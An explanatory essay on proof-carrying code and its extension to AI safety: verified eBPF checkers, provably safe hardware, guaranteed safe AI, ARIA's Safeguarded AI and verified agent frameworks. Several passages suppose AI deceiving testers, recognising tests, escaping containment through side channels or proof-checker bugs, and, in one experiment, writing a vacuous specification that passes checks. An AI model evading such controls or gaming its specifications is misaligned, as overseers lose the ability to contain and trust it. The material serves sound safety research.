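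A dishonest producer could attach the proof for the correct loop. The receiver would compute the formula from the faulty code, and the check would fail at the step that needs i < n, because only i ≤ n is available. The producer could instead claim a stronger invariant, i < n, but a false invariant makes the formula impossible to prove. The formula would then require 0 < n at the start, which is false for an empty array, and i + 1 < n after each round, which is false at the end of the array.

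This formula does not prove that the loop ends. Necula and Lee's policy for packet filters forbade backward jumps, so every filter had to finish.

### Finding a proof and checking one

Necula and Lee wrote four packet filters, of 8 to 47 instructions, for the DEC Alpha processor. Their theorem prover, which they described as a toy, took about 5 to 10 seconds to find each proof when it needed no help. Checking was thousands of times faster, at 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds, because the checker only had to follow the steps the prover had found. As in Lean, checking a proof amounted to checking types, and the checker was about five pages of C.

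The proof-carrying filters ran about ten times faster than equivalent ones on the BSD Packet Filter, the usual system at the time, which interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses as it ran. They were about 25% faster than filters with memory checks inserted into their machine code. After 1,200 packets, or roughly a second of traffic on the network Necula and Lee recorded, one of the filters had saved enough time over the interpreter to make up for checking its proof.

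None of the four filters had a loop. When Necula and Lee tried a 39-instruction routine with a loop, its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check, but they had to write the loop invariant by hand. They regarded finding invariants as the main obstacle to automating the method. Proofs can also grow exponentially with the length of a program that has many branches in a row, although Necula and Lee had not seen this in practice.

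The producer can make the work easier by adding a run-time test just before a doubtful read, which slows the program slightly but supplies the missing fact. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) suggests another way, which is to have a compiler for a type-safe language produce the proof along with the machine code. In a later textbook chapter, Necula explains that the loop invariants are then little more than a list of the types of the values in the registers, which the compiler already knows. This works well if the policy resembles the language's type rules, but other policies usually require a person's help.

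### Doing without the formula generator

The receiver still has to trust the generator that translates the program into formulas, just as Dafny users have to trust Dafny's translation. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) describes one such system whose generator was 23,000 lines of C, and calls a machine-checked proof that a complete generator is correct "a daunting task".

He proposed to do without it. The receiver describes each instruction in a general-purpose logic, as a relation between the registers and memory before a step and after it. The policy is part of this relation, so a load instruction, for example, has a next state only if the address is readable. The real processor would load from any address, but in the description a load from an unreadable address leaves the machine stuck. A program is safe if, wherever the receiver places it in memory, every state it can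 reach has a next state. The faulty array loop is unsafe because it gets stuck at a load from address 1024.

The producer must now prove safety from this definition. The generator's rules, such as replacing i with i + 1, become lemmas that the producer must also prove. But the producer can use any style of argument or type system, since the receiver has none built in. The xv6 proof is similar in that its rules for instructions are theorems about the machine model.

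Appel's group described much of the SPARC processor's instruction set in about 1,600 lines. Instructions they left out count as illegal, which may limit a compiler but can't make an unsafe program pass. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* reported in 2002 that the whole trusted base, including the logic, the definition of safety and the checker, came to less than 2,700 lines.

A smaller trusted base makes more work for the code producer. Necula's chapter defends a larger verifier for this reason, conceding that it is somewhat less trustworthy but noting that it had handled very large programs. The Princeton project took most of a decade. Its web page, *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, cites a 2010 paper as the one that combined all the parts.

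### Keel: a verified checker in the Linux kernel

Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel in a format called eBPF, which grew out of the BSD Packet Filter. A kernel component called the verifier analyses each program, which normally comes without a proof, and rejects it unless the analysis shows that it is safe.

The analysis tracks a range of possible values for each register but not the relations between registers, so it rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two blocks of data into an 800-byte buffer. The first is u bytes long, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at position u and is at most 800 − u bytes long, so it can't go past position 800. The verifier tracks only that the second block's start and length are each between 0 and 800, so it calculates that the block might end at position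 1,600 and rejects the program.

In a proposal to the kernel's developers, Sun (2025), in *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, described a remedy called the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF). When the verifier can't establish a condition, it constructs a formula for the case in which the program gets to this point and the condition fails. In the example this is

0 ≤ u ≤ 800 and u + (800 − u) > 800

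A program outside the kernel passes the formula to a solver, which returns a proof that no value of u makes it true. The kernel checks the proof, called a certificate, and the verifier continues. The solver has more than 500,000 lines of code, all outside the trusted base, while BCF's checker has about 5,000. With BCF, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected.

The kernel's security then depends on those 5,000 lines, which nobody had proved correct. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in them while building Keel, a replacement that accepts the same certificates. For some kinds of step, the checker accepted whatever conclusion the certificate gave. They found another bug when they could not prove one of the checker's rules in Lean. The rule compares y × a with x × a without doing the multiplications, which is right for whole numbers but fails when a product overflows.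 With 8-bit numbers, 64 × 2 wraps round to −128, which is less than 0 × 2, so the comparison is true but the rule's replacement for it is false. They used that contradiction to build a 13-step certificate that BCF's checker accepted as a proof that any formula is impossible to satisfy. A kernel with Keel rejected it.

**What is proved.** Keel consists of about 6,600 lines of C. Its theorems, which Lean checks, cover every possible certificate, including malformed and malicious ones:

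- Keel accepts a certificate only if no values satisfy the formula.
- It never performs an operation that C leaves undefined, and it frees all the memory it allocates, even when the kernel refuses a request for more.
- Its running time and memory use are at most proportional to the size of the input. Keel sets a budget for each at the start, deducts from it before any work whose amount depends on the input, and rejects the certificate if the budget runs out.

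The researchers first wrote the checker as a mathematical function in Lean and proved its logic sound. They then represented the C program inside Lean and proved that it refines the function. The refinement proof has about 52,000 lines, and the proof for time and memory has about 13,000. AI tools helped write the program and the proofs under the researchers' direction.

**Cost and coverage.** Cai and colleagues compared the two checkers on BCF's own test collection, using Linux 6.19 with BCF's changes applied:

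| | BCF's checker | Keel |
|---|---|---|
| Program files loaded, out of 1,588 | 1,226 | 1,226 |
| Separate certificates accepted, out of 1,891 | 1,522 | 1,538 |
| Time to check a typical certificate | 12–13 µs | 12–13 µs |
| Median time for the largest 1.4% | 110 µs | 55 µs |
| Median peak memory | 10 KB | 13 KB |

Verification therefore increased memory use but did not reduce speed. Keel is faster on large certificates mainly because it stores each expression only once, so it can compare two expressions by comparing their positions. Many of the 1,588 files come from the same source code compiled with different settings, and Sun explained on the kernel mailing list that 512 remain after removing duplicates. Both kernels rejected the other 362 files, so a correct checker does not by itself get more of these programs accepted.

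Keel's trusted base still includes the verifier that builds the formula, the C compiler, the description of the kernel functions Keel calls, and a 268-line program that prints the C code. Sun's proposal changes about 1,400 lines of the verifier's source file, largely to build these formulas, and Keel's theorems don't cover those changes. If the verifier built the wrong formula, Keel could correctly accept a proof of it and the kernel would load an unsafe program, which is the weakness Appel wanted to remove.

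### What the policy leaves out

The receiver writes the policy, and the proof guarantees only what the policy specifies. Necula and Lee's packet-filter policy covers memory, reserved registers and termination, so a filter that discards every packet satisfies it.

Policies can cover more than memory. Necula's chapter gives the example of a host that lets a visiting program read local files and send data over the network, but not send anything after reading a file. The generator keeps a record of the program's calls, and at each call to the sending function it adds the condition that the record contains no earlier read. The producer must prove this for every path through the program. The rule forbids sending even harmless data after a read, and it covers only the two functions it names. If the host later offered a way to write to a folder that other computers can see, a program could leak a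 file through it and still obey the policy.

Fink (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, describes a Linux prototype in which certificates cover whole programs, including their loop invariants, and treats the policy as a central problem. The policy has to cover every instruction, every kernel function a program may call, and the resources the kernel manages for it, and it has to change whenever the kernel's interfaces do. Fink asks the kernel's developers whether anyone could maintain such a policy.

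## The case that proofs can bound what powerful AI does in the world

A packet filter can do harm only through the kernel that runs it, so a proof check at that one point is enough to keep a hostile filter out. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research propose putting the same kind of check in front of every machine through which an AI could do serious harm, such as data-centre chips, drones and DNA synthesizers. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and the more powerful systems that may follow it.

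A powerful AI might deceive its testers, manipulate its operators and find flaws that nobody else has noticed. But however intelligent it is, it can't prove a false statement or do something that is provably impossible. People could therefore rely on its proofs without trusting the AI itself, as with proof-carrying code.

Tegmark and Omohundro value efforts to train models to behave well, but consider them inadequate against an adversary, who can download a model with public weights and retrain it to do harm. Testing can reveal a problem but can't show that none exists.

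### Why they call it the only path

Their title calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI". The argument that it is the only path starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms.

A computer has a finite number of states, some of which may be unsafe. In principle, one could list every state it can reach from its starting state under any input. If none of these is unsafe, the list is a proof of safety, though it may be far too long to write down. Otherwise, the inputs that lead to an unsafe state are an attack. So if a safety property has no proof, there is a way to violate it, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect that a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find it.

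A system could be safe without anyone having proved it. The argument for requiring proof before trusting it is that people would otherwise have to rely on evidence, which a clever adversary can fake.

### One request, from design to machine

Tegmark and Omohundro discuss a scenario in which terrorists use an AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make its DNA and release it from drones. They want a proof check at every stage. An ordinary DNA order shows how the components they propose would work together.

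Suppose a researcher asks an AI to design a DNA sequence for a new enzyme. The design software runs on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models. In this scheme the GPU is *provably compliant hardware*, meaning it runs only proof-carrying code, which comes with a proof that it meets the GPU's specification.

The AI sends the finished sequence to a DNA synthesizer. If the synthesizer's policy were only a list of forbidden sequences, the machine could check the order against the list without a proof. A proof becomes useful when the policy is harder to evaluate, such as a limit on the enzyme's toxicity according to an agreed biological model. The AI would then have to send a proof that the enzyme stays below the limit, and the synthesizer would only have to check the proof.

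The synthesizer enforces a *provable contract*, which Tegmark and Omohundro describe as a generalization of the smart contracts used on blockchains. A smart contract carries out a transaction only when coded conditions hold, and a provable contract applies such conditions to a physical action. Here it might require a licensed laboratory's digital signature as well as the proof. If either is missing, the secure hardware inside the synthesizer doesn't let it run. The machine is supposed to be physically unable to break the rule, whereas the law might punish a laboratory for breaking it.

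Someone without a proof might try to open the synthesizer and bypass the check. Sensors inside would detect this and erase the cryptographic keys that the machine needs, a technique called zeroisation. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that an attacker who spends enough energy can probably destroy any device, so the network has to withstand the loss of some devices. They also note that attackers could trigger the erasure on purpose to disable machines.

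When a new pathogen appears, somebody has to change the policy. A *provable meta-contract* controls how people may create or change other contracts, for example by a precisely defined vote. All of these are *provably compliant systems*, meaning hardware, software, social arrangements or combinations of them that provably meet a formal specification.

Some useful rules don't require a model of biology. A GPU could need a steady supply of digital tokens, which a regulator could withhold to shut it down. It could also stop working outside a permitted area or block an AI from running after its expiry date. Tegmark and Omohundro propose starting with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then moving on to GPUs and the factories that make them. Governments would require manufacturers of powerful hardware to build in the checks, much as they require drug companies to show that a medicine is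 safe before selling it.

### Turning what a neural network knows into code

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful programs people deploy with safety proofs won't be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. They argue that replacing the networks would sacrifice little performance. Neural networks learn well because small changes to their parameters have gradual effects, which lets training improve them step by step. Once a network has found a good algorithm, an ordinary program can run it just as efficiently.

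The remaining problem is extracting the algorithm from the neural network. A language model could write it down as code, much like a physicist writing down the equations for a falling object. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI may have to reach AGI before it can do this with everything it knows, and some researchers think that would be too late. Alternatively, a second AI could study the first one's network and reconstruct its algorithms. This would automate mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the parts of a neural network compute.

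Tegmark (2025) made this the centre of his proposal in a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*. He suggests that instead of deploying their most powerful neural networks, people use them to discover algorithms and write verified code. He calls this "vericoding". The person writes only the specification, and AI systems can already do the rest for many benchmark problems.

Tegmark points out that cats can't write code and that people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into code. He conjectures that this fraction grows with intelligence. If so, a more capable AI would be easier to replace with software that people can trust. He compares this to an AI researcher who invents a better way to fly a rocket to the space station. People would ask for the code and verify it rather than put the researcher at the controls. His group is now working with the Beneficial AI Foundation to verify the messaging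 app Signal.

### A guarantee relative to a world model

A proof about a messaging app can be entirely about software, but a proof that nobody gets hurt needs a mathematical description of people and their surroundings. Tegmark and Omohundro joined 15 other researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, to set out a broader framework that makes this description explicit. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe AI system by three parts:

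- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a guarantee, such as a proof, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

They don't require certainty. A typical guarantee is an upper limit on the probability that something goes wrong. If π is the AI's way of choosing actions and M is the set of probability distributions over outcomes that the world model allows when the AI uses π, the guarantee is

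for every P in M, P(the specification is violated) ≤ p

M can contain many distributions because people often can't justify a single one. Suppose the motorized carriage in the workshop now has a sensor that stops it when a hand is in the way, and that the sensor misses a hand at most once in 10,000 trips. If workers put a hand on the rail on one trip in 100, the chance of injury is at most one in a million per trip. But workers who trust the sensor may become careless, so the world model can instead allow any behaviour, including a hand on the rail on every trip. The chance of injury is then at most one in 10,000 per trip, however the workers behave. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to treat human behaviour this way where an accurate model of it would be too complex to understand.

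The world model may itself be wrong, and they give a simple formula for that case. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and a proof shows that the AI meets its specification for n steps according to the model. The AI should then meet it in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million and the AI acts once a second, this bound is about 92% after a day and practically zero after a year. One remedy is to approve an AI only for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe state. Dalrymple and colleagues also want software to compare the world model with what happens and switch to a backup system when the two differ.

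**Grades.** The framework covers methods of very different strength. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned simulator that people can't inspect | Human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against scientists' own | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | Standard tests |
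| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formulas for a few manageable properties | Tests with randomly varied conditions |
| 4 | Proved to be a sound simplification of physical laws | Logic that uses neural networks to recognize human concepts | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None needed, as the specification holds in all possible worlds | Formulas that AI writes and people audit | Search that also uses the AI's internal states |
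| 6 | | Handwritten formulas for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want in every context | Such sampling, aimed first at likely failures |
| 8 | | | Sampling with known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | | | Proved limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Proved limit, with a proof short enough for people to read |

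They say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The proofs about seL4 and xv6 would be at level 9, since a machine can check them but nobody could read them in full. Engineers can also mix levels within one system, perhaps using a very strict model for its sensors and a looser one for the people around it.

Some critics think the world is too complex to model accurately enough for proofs about real-world effects. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee without making it false. They also argue that an AI needs to predict the world well to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, so if such an AI is possible, a good enough model should be too. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and writing them down in a world model lets regulators and the public dispute them.

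Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how developers build the AI itself, so it may be a neural network that nobody understands. They suggest that writing an understandable model of the AI's surroundings may be easier than understanding the AI, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than the play of a strong player, but they regard this as a question to settle by experiment.

### From proposal to programme

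In July 2024 Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, another of the framework's co-authors, listed projects that would help people prepare for the AI tools they expected within a couple of years. They advised this preparation over putting great effort into building systems with existing tools. The projects include a library of reusable safety specifications, a formal model of mechanical engineering, tamper-evident sensors, and small demonstration networks with proofs from the hardware up, which others could adopt after a serious AI incident. Another is a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. Like the larger projects, it needs a definition of what must be prevented, in this case picking, a model of the physical system, in this case how metal parts move, and a proof that connects them.

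The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. Its first director was David Dalrymple, a lead author of the framework. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the original plan, in which AI systems would help to build a "gatekeeper" for other AI systems:

1. Experts and AI assistants write a world model and a safety specification together, and people review every change.
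2. Developers train an AI to control something, such as part of an electricity grid, in a way that lends itself to proof.
3. Another AI searches for a proof that the chance of an unsafe outcome is below the limit, under all the starting conditions in the model.
4. A proof checker, itself verified, examines the proof. The controller goes into use only if the proof is valid.

Dalrymple gives an example of a specification. It compares two runs of the world model with the same random events, one with the AI in control and one in which it does nothing:

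P(someone is harmed with the AI in control who would not have been harmed if it did nothing) < 1/10,000

An accident that would have happened anyway therefore doesn't count against the AI.

Some controllers may be too complex to verify in advance. Dalrymple's plan allows for a checker that works while the controller runs and approves each action only if a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. Suppose the carriage is moving at 1,000 millimetres per second, 500 millimetres from a wall, and its brakes need 250 millimetres to stop it. The AI requests to continue at that speed for a fifth of a second. The checker approves, because the remaining 300 millimetres would be enough to stop. The AI then repeats the request, which would leave only 100 millimetres. The checker rejects it and the brakes come on, so the carriage stops 50 millimetres from the wall. By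 induction, if stopping is possible at the start, it remains possible after every approved action. The AI could be any program, because this argument relies only on the checker, the brakes and the model of how the carriage moves.

Dalrymple also had a political aim: he hoped for a scientific consensus that people could use advanced AI only inside such systems and still get much of its benefit. Using a simplified game-theoretic model, he argued that competing developers could agree to this if it made unrestricted AI safe to use in under 15 years and meanwhile delivered more than 5% of its economic value. In its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (August 2024), ARIA was still considering joint working groups and shared funding with other countries.

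ARIA originally divided the work into mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. In November 2025 it cancelled the machine-learning part, just before applications for that part's main phase closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary AI development would soon supply many of the abilities ARIA had meant to fund.

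ARIA then dropped the next phase of its work on physical applications such as energy and supply chains, although existing projects could finish. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a further reason. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a much less risky way to offer advanced AI than a general-purpose chatbot, on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA says that events have proved this assumption false.

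Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, succeeded Dalrymple as director and published a second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. In it, she moves the £18 million set aside for machine learning into tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and models. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and physical systems remain a later goal. It is due to end in late 2027.

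ARIA has since given eight cybersecurity projects £22 million. The call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), limits its main claim to "pure cyber" attacks, which consist of sending bits to a machine. The claim is that the possible behaviours of code can in principle be specified completely, so a proof that rules out the unwanted ones leaves an attacker nothing to exploit. It excludes stolen passwords, misconfigured systems, supply-chain tampering and physical side channels, which reveal information through effects such as power use. ARIA also planned for an independent team to attack each verified system in eight-week cycles, because specifications may be incomplete and assumptions may fail.

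### The premises

Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that a proof exists, but somebody has to find it. Every version of the case therefore assumes that AI can prove useful properties of programs as large as the ones people depend on, at a cost they will accept.

The specifications also have to express what people care about. Tegmark and Omohundro want to begin with rules that are easy to state, such as that nobody can log in without valid credentials, and they don't claim to know how to formalize "don't harm humans". Any rule has to remain adequate when an AI more intelligent than the people who wrote it looks for harmful actions that the rule happens to allow.

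A guarantee about physical harm needs a world model that covers every way the AI's actions could cause that harm, or overestimates the danger where it can't be exact. A guarantee for Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA synthesizer needs such a model, but ARIA's cybersecurity projects mostly don't, because a proof about a firewall requires a model of a computer but not of biology or human behaviour.

The hardware that checks proofs and carries out actions has to work as its model describes, including when someone heats it, opens it or feeds its sensors false readings.

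For proofs to bound what AI does, dangerous actions must also pass through machines that demand a proof. An AI could avoid this requirement by using an uncontrolled DNA synthesizer or a data centre full of ordinary GPUs, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro call for a global standard. Unless governments can force everyone to use verified systems, those systems must also be useful enough for people to choose them. Tegmark thinks their usefulness depends on how much of a neural network's ability AI can turn into verifiable code, while Dalrymple thinks it depends on whether people can prove enough about a system that still contains the network.

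## The case for proof as one safeguard among several

Dougherty wants proofs only where a model of a computer is enough. In 2025 he argued that a proof closes the implementation gap but leaves the others open. An attacker can't exploit a coding mistake in a verified program, and has to look instead for something the specification omits or for a side channel, such as running time.

He therefore treats proof as one layer in what security engineers call the Swiss cheese model, in which every safeguard has holes and an attack succeeds only when the holes in all the layers line up. Verification ensures that a program's code matches its specification, but the system around the program still has many holes.

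Dougherty originally named his newsletter after the guaranteed safe AI framework that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed. He renamed it *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025), partly because the word "guarantee" doesn't suggest the Swiss cheese model, in which several imperfect safeguards are layered. He still liked the framework's paper but found it "very scifi", and thought there was more to gain from fairly easy work that nobody does by default. Omohundro has told Dougherty that he would rather try to close the gap between specifications and the real world than fully embrace layered defence.

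Dougherty also rejects the idea of proving that a neural network is "aligned", meaning that it pursues what people want. Such a proof would need a formula for what people want, and he expects an AI that optimizes hard against any such formula to find loopholes in it. He expects the same problem with any formalization of mechanical engineering, which Omohundro hopes to achieve.

The proof would also have to cover the network itself. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved statements about how well tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, perform a simple task. Dougherty considers this nearly a negative result, because the computation required grew almost as the cube of the network's width. At that rate, a network 100 times as wide would need nearly a million times as much computation.

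Dougherty would rather have AI write proofs about ordinary software. A researcher in AI control, the study of how to use untrustworthy models safely, told him that their survival plan relied heavily on SSH, the program administrators use to log in to distant computers. A proof about SSH would strengthen that plan without requiring a theory of the AI's goals. Dougherty would also use proofs to restrict the AI's output.

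### Confining an AI's output to a specification

His small contracting firm, Forall LLC, hosts his prototype, which applies proof-carrying code to a language model. The user writes a precondition and a postcondition in Lean. The model writes a program in IMP, a toy language with little more than variables, conditionals and loops, and must supply a proof that the program meets this specification. The prototype releases the program only if the proof passes the check.

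Suppose a user wants z to be the larger of x and y. The precondition is that x = a and y = b, where a and b can be any whole numbers. The postcondition is

z ≥ a and z ≥ b and (z = a or z = b)

The model might return

`if x > y then z := x else z := y`

If x is greater than y, the program sets z to a, which exceeds b. Otherwise it sets z to b, which is at least a. A model that returned `z := x` would have to prove that a ≥ b for all whole numbers a and b, and no such proof exists. So the user doesn't have to read the program or know why the model wrote it.

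Dougherty found that the proof cost between 1.5 and 4.2 times as much as the program, a ratio called the "verification burden". *Toronto AI Safety Meetup* (2025), an attendee's notes on a talk about the prototype, gives the ratio in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If a program takes 1,000 tokens, its proof takes another 1,500 to 4,200. According to the notes, the method didn't work well with the leading models of the time. Models have since become much better at proofs, but the ratios come from toy programs and are probably higher for real software such as the xv6 kernel.

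Much of the prototype's security comes from how little an IMP program can do. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who hands confidential data to a program that someone else wrote. The program might give wrong answers, and he knew no general technical remedy for that "short of program certification". It might also leak the data to its owner. To prevent leaks, he looked for constraints that would hold in any program at all, even if some programs stopped working as a result:

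- A confined program must be memoryless, so that it can't keep data from one call and hand it over in another.
- It must call no other program. Lampson found this rule, total isolation, impractical, and offered a weaker one called transitivity: a confined program may call another if the other is either trusted or confined too.
- The caller must determine everything the program puts into any channel that could carry information out. Lampson called this masking. It applies even to the bill, because the program's owner gets a copy. He compared the arrangement to a purchase order, in which the customer states the price and the supplier may refuse.
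- The operating system must enforce the caller's choices, if necessary by slowing the program down.

IMP's design meets these rules almost completely. A program starts with the values the user gives it and keeps nothing when it ends. The language has no command for opening a file, sending a message or calling another program. A program's only output is the final values of its variables, which the postcondition can restrict. The exception is the time a real computer takes to run the program, which a Hoare triple does not cover.

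An IMP program can calculate an answer but can't save it. Dougherty wrote in 2025 that proofs about effects, such as writing to a disk, were a long way off, but the xv6 theorem already covers a disk and a console. Unlike an IMP program, a program that can write to a disk doesn't automatically meet Lampson's rules, so somebody has to decide which effects to allow.

### Proving the software around an AI agent

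A language model produces only text. To make it an agent, programmers connect it to an agentic framework, an ordinary program that reads the text and carries out the actions it specifies, such as opening a file. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verify the framework rather than the model.

They declare the AI in Dafny as a method that returns an action, and give the method no body. Since Dafny knows nothing about how the method chooses, it accepts a proof only if the proof works for every action the method could return. A much simplified framework might look like this:

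```
action := any value of type Action
if action is Read(path) and path is in the workspace
  then read the file at path
  else do nothing
```

The claim is that the framework reads only files in the workspace. If the test succeeds, the file is in the workspace, and if it fails, the framework reads nothing. The argument holds whether the action came from an honest model, a deceptive one or a random number generator, because no step depends on the action's source.

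Moon and Varshney prove a general version. Call the framework's state before a step s, the AI's action a, the resulting event e and the state afterwards s′. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) specifies which steps are acceptable. The theorem is that for every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, …, and every step i,

Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁)

The proof uses refinement. It first shows that a simple abstract model of the framework obeys its policy for every sequence of actions, and then that each step of the framework matches a step of the abstract model with the same action. The framework therefore obeys the policy too.

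Moon and Varshney applied this method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. In this version, its agents choose among four kinds of action. The policy lets an agent read files only under a chosen folder, call only the tools on a list, and take only a limited number of steps. AI models wrote the specification and the proofs in four runs, covering two example agents. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny checked each path through an agent's workflow in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Dafny then compiled the verified code to Python. When Moon and Varshney tested the Python code with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

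The AI that wrote the safety property normally couldn't see the framework's code, because an AI that can see the code might write a property that merely describes it. As an experiment, Moon and Varshney gave it access. For an agent that looks up documents, it wrote a property whose list of tool calls was always empty. The property required every call on the list to be permitted, which is true of any empty list, so it held but guaranteed nothing. Dafny accepted it, and so did three automatic checks meant to catch bad specifications.

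The theorem covers *modelled boundary events*, which are entries in the Dafny model that stand for file reads, tool calls and steps. It bounds what the agent really does only if each of the agent's effects goes through the framework and appears in the model as an event. Moon and Varshney assume this condition, which they call effect exclusivity. The theorem does not cover faults in the Python interpreter, the operating system or the hardware.

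They therefore recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, which uses the operating system to restrict the whole process. Sandboxes have weaknesses too. Many depend on the Linux kernel, and in April 2026 researchers disclosed a kernel flaw that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade.

The policy is also narrower than its English description suggests. For files, the formula checks only whether the path begins with the folder's name, so the guarantee depends on every such path leading into the folder. For tools, it checks whether the tool is on the list but not what the agent asks the tool to do. If the list includes a command shell, which can run almost anything, the proof guarantees very little. Narrowing the interface strengthens the guarantee but makes the agent less useful. Moon and Varshney have not yet tried the method on a large framework with dozens of kinds of action.

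Looking up a tool in a list is easy, but some policies have no quick test. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) handles these by requiring a proof with every tool call. A gate called the Airlock computes the conditions the call must meet to obey a contract, and a proof checker checks the AI's proof before the call runs. The recorded state then always satisfies the contract, whatever calls and proofs the AI submits. The paper separately sets out the further conditions needed for the recorded state to match the world.

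### Answers that come with proofs

In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) extend the idea from programs and actions to answers, and call this proof-carrying output. A named authority publishes a formula φ that a computer can evaluate. Given a set of signed documents x, the AI's answer y complies when φ(x, y) = 1. They built three demonstrations, for tax, self-driving vehicles and online recommendations.

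For example, suppose the tax is 20% of income above 10,000. When a signed statement lists an income of 40,000, φ is true only if the answer is 6,000. The AI sends that answer with a proof in Rocq, and the taxpayer uses an independent program to check the proof.

Before filing the return, the taxpayer also makes a cryptographic commitment to the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the time and the version of the checking program, and records it on a ledger that only accepts additions. Nobody else can read the contents of the commitment, and the taxpayer can't change them afterwards. If an auditor asks, the taxpayer reveals the contents and shows that the justification existed before the return was filed.

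Anyone could check a rule this simple by doing the arithmetic, so the record adds more than the proof does. Avni and colleagues describe the record as their main contribution to security. If the income statement is false, the tax will be wrong but still comply with the rule. Avni and colleagues' work does not cover the truth of the inputs, the correctness of the formula or ordinary prose.

Tax is one of the tasks best suited to this method because, as *Law And Order* (2026) points out, tax forms come with official instructions for calculating each cell. But the instructions are in English, and somebody has to turn them into formulas. In *Law And Order*, a language model does this, and its code passes only if it reproduces every cell in a set of example returns. This is a test rather than a proof, so mistakes could remain in situations that the examples don't include.

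### Why a better model doesn't weaken the theorem

Most evidence about an AI's safety concerns a particular model, so testers have to start again with its successor, which may also be better at recognizing tests. Moon and Varshney's theorem doesn't refer to the model. It covers every sequence of actions that the interface allows, so it still holds for a more intelligent model, which has to choose from the same actions. Max von Hippel, who co-founded the start-up Benchify, similarly writes in *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* (2026) that the approach is "about the box, not the monster you put in it".

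The theorem stays true however capable the AI is, but the deployed system can still become less safe as the AI improves. The theorem assumes that the running software behaves as its formal model describes. Whether the two differ doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, but a more capable AI is more likely to find a difference. Moon and Varshney reply that people can audit and repair such differences, and that the work grows with the size of the framework rather than with the ability of the AI. This is an advantage over having to understand each new AI model, provided that the auditors find the differences before the AI does.

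People who rely on proofs for safety would also have to audit the proof checker. In *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* (2026), Dougherty and von Hippel point to the public bug list of Agda, a proof assistant, which had 74 closed and 9 open entries labeled as allowing proofs of false statements. An AI that found such a bug could prove that any program meets any specification. Lean, another proof assistant, now has a separate tool for checking proofs from untrusted authors.

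Dougherty accepts that a superintelligence could probably get out of a formally verified box through side channels. He is betting that AI will become far better than people at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous, which would leave a period when boxes are both affordable and useful. The xv6 proof suggests that he is right about AI's ability to write proofs, but nobody knows how long the period will last.

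Safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a verified framework and a sandbox would each fail against one attack in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail against one attack in 10,000. An AI that studies both and waits until it can defeat them together would succeed more often. A second sandbox on the same Linux kernel would add little protection, because both sandboxes would rely on that kernel. Training the model to behave well is more plausibly a separate safeguard, because it doesn't rely on the kernel and the proof about the framework doesn't rely on the training.

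### Tasks without a usable specification

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) rejects machine-checked proofs as a general answer to untrustworthy AI because people know how to formally verify very few of the outputs they might want from it. That was a fair description in 2023. AI has since produced proofs about kernels, libraries and famous mathematical conjectures, so a larger share of its outputs can be checked, and software is one of the main things people now want from AI.

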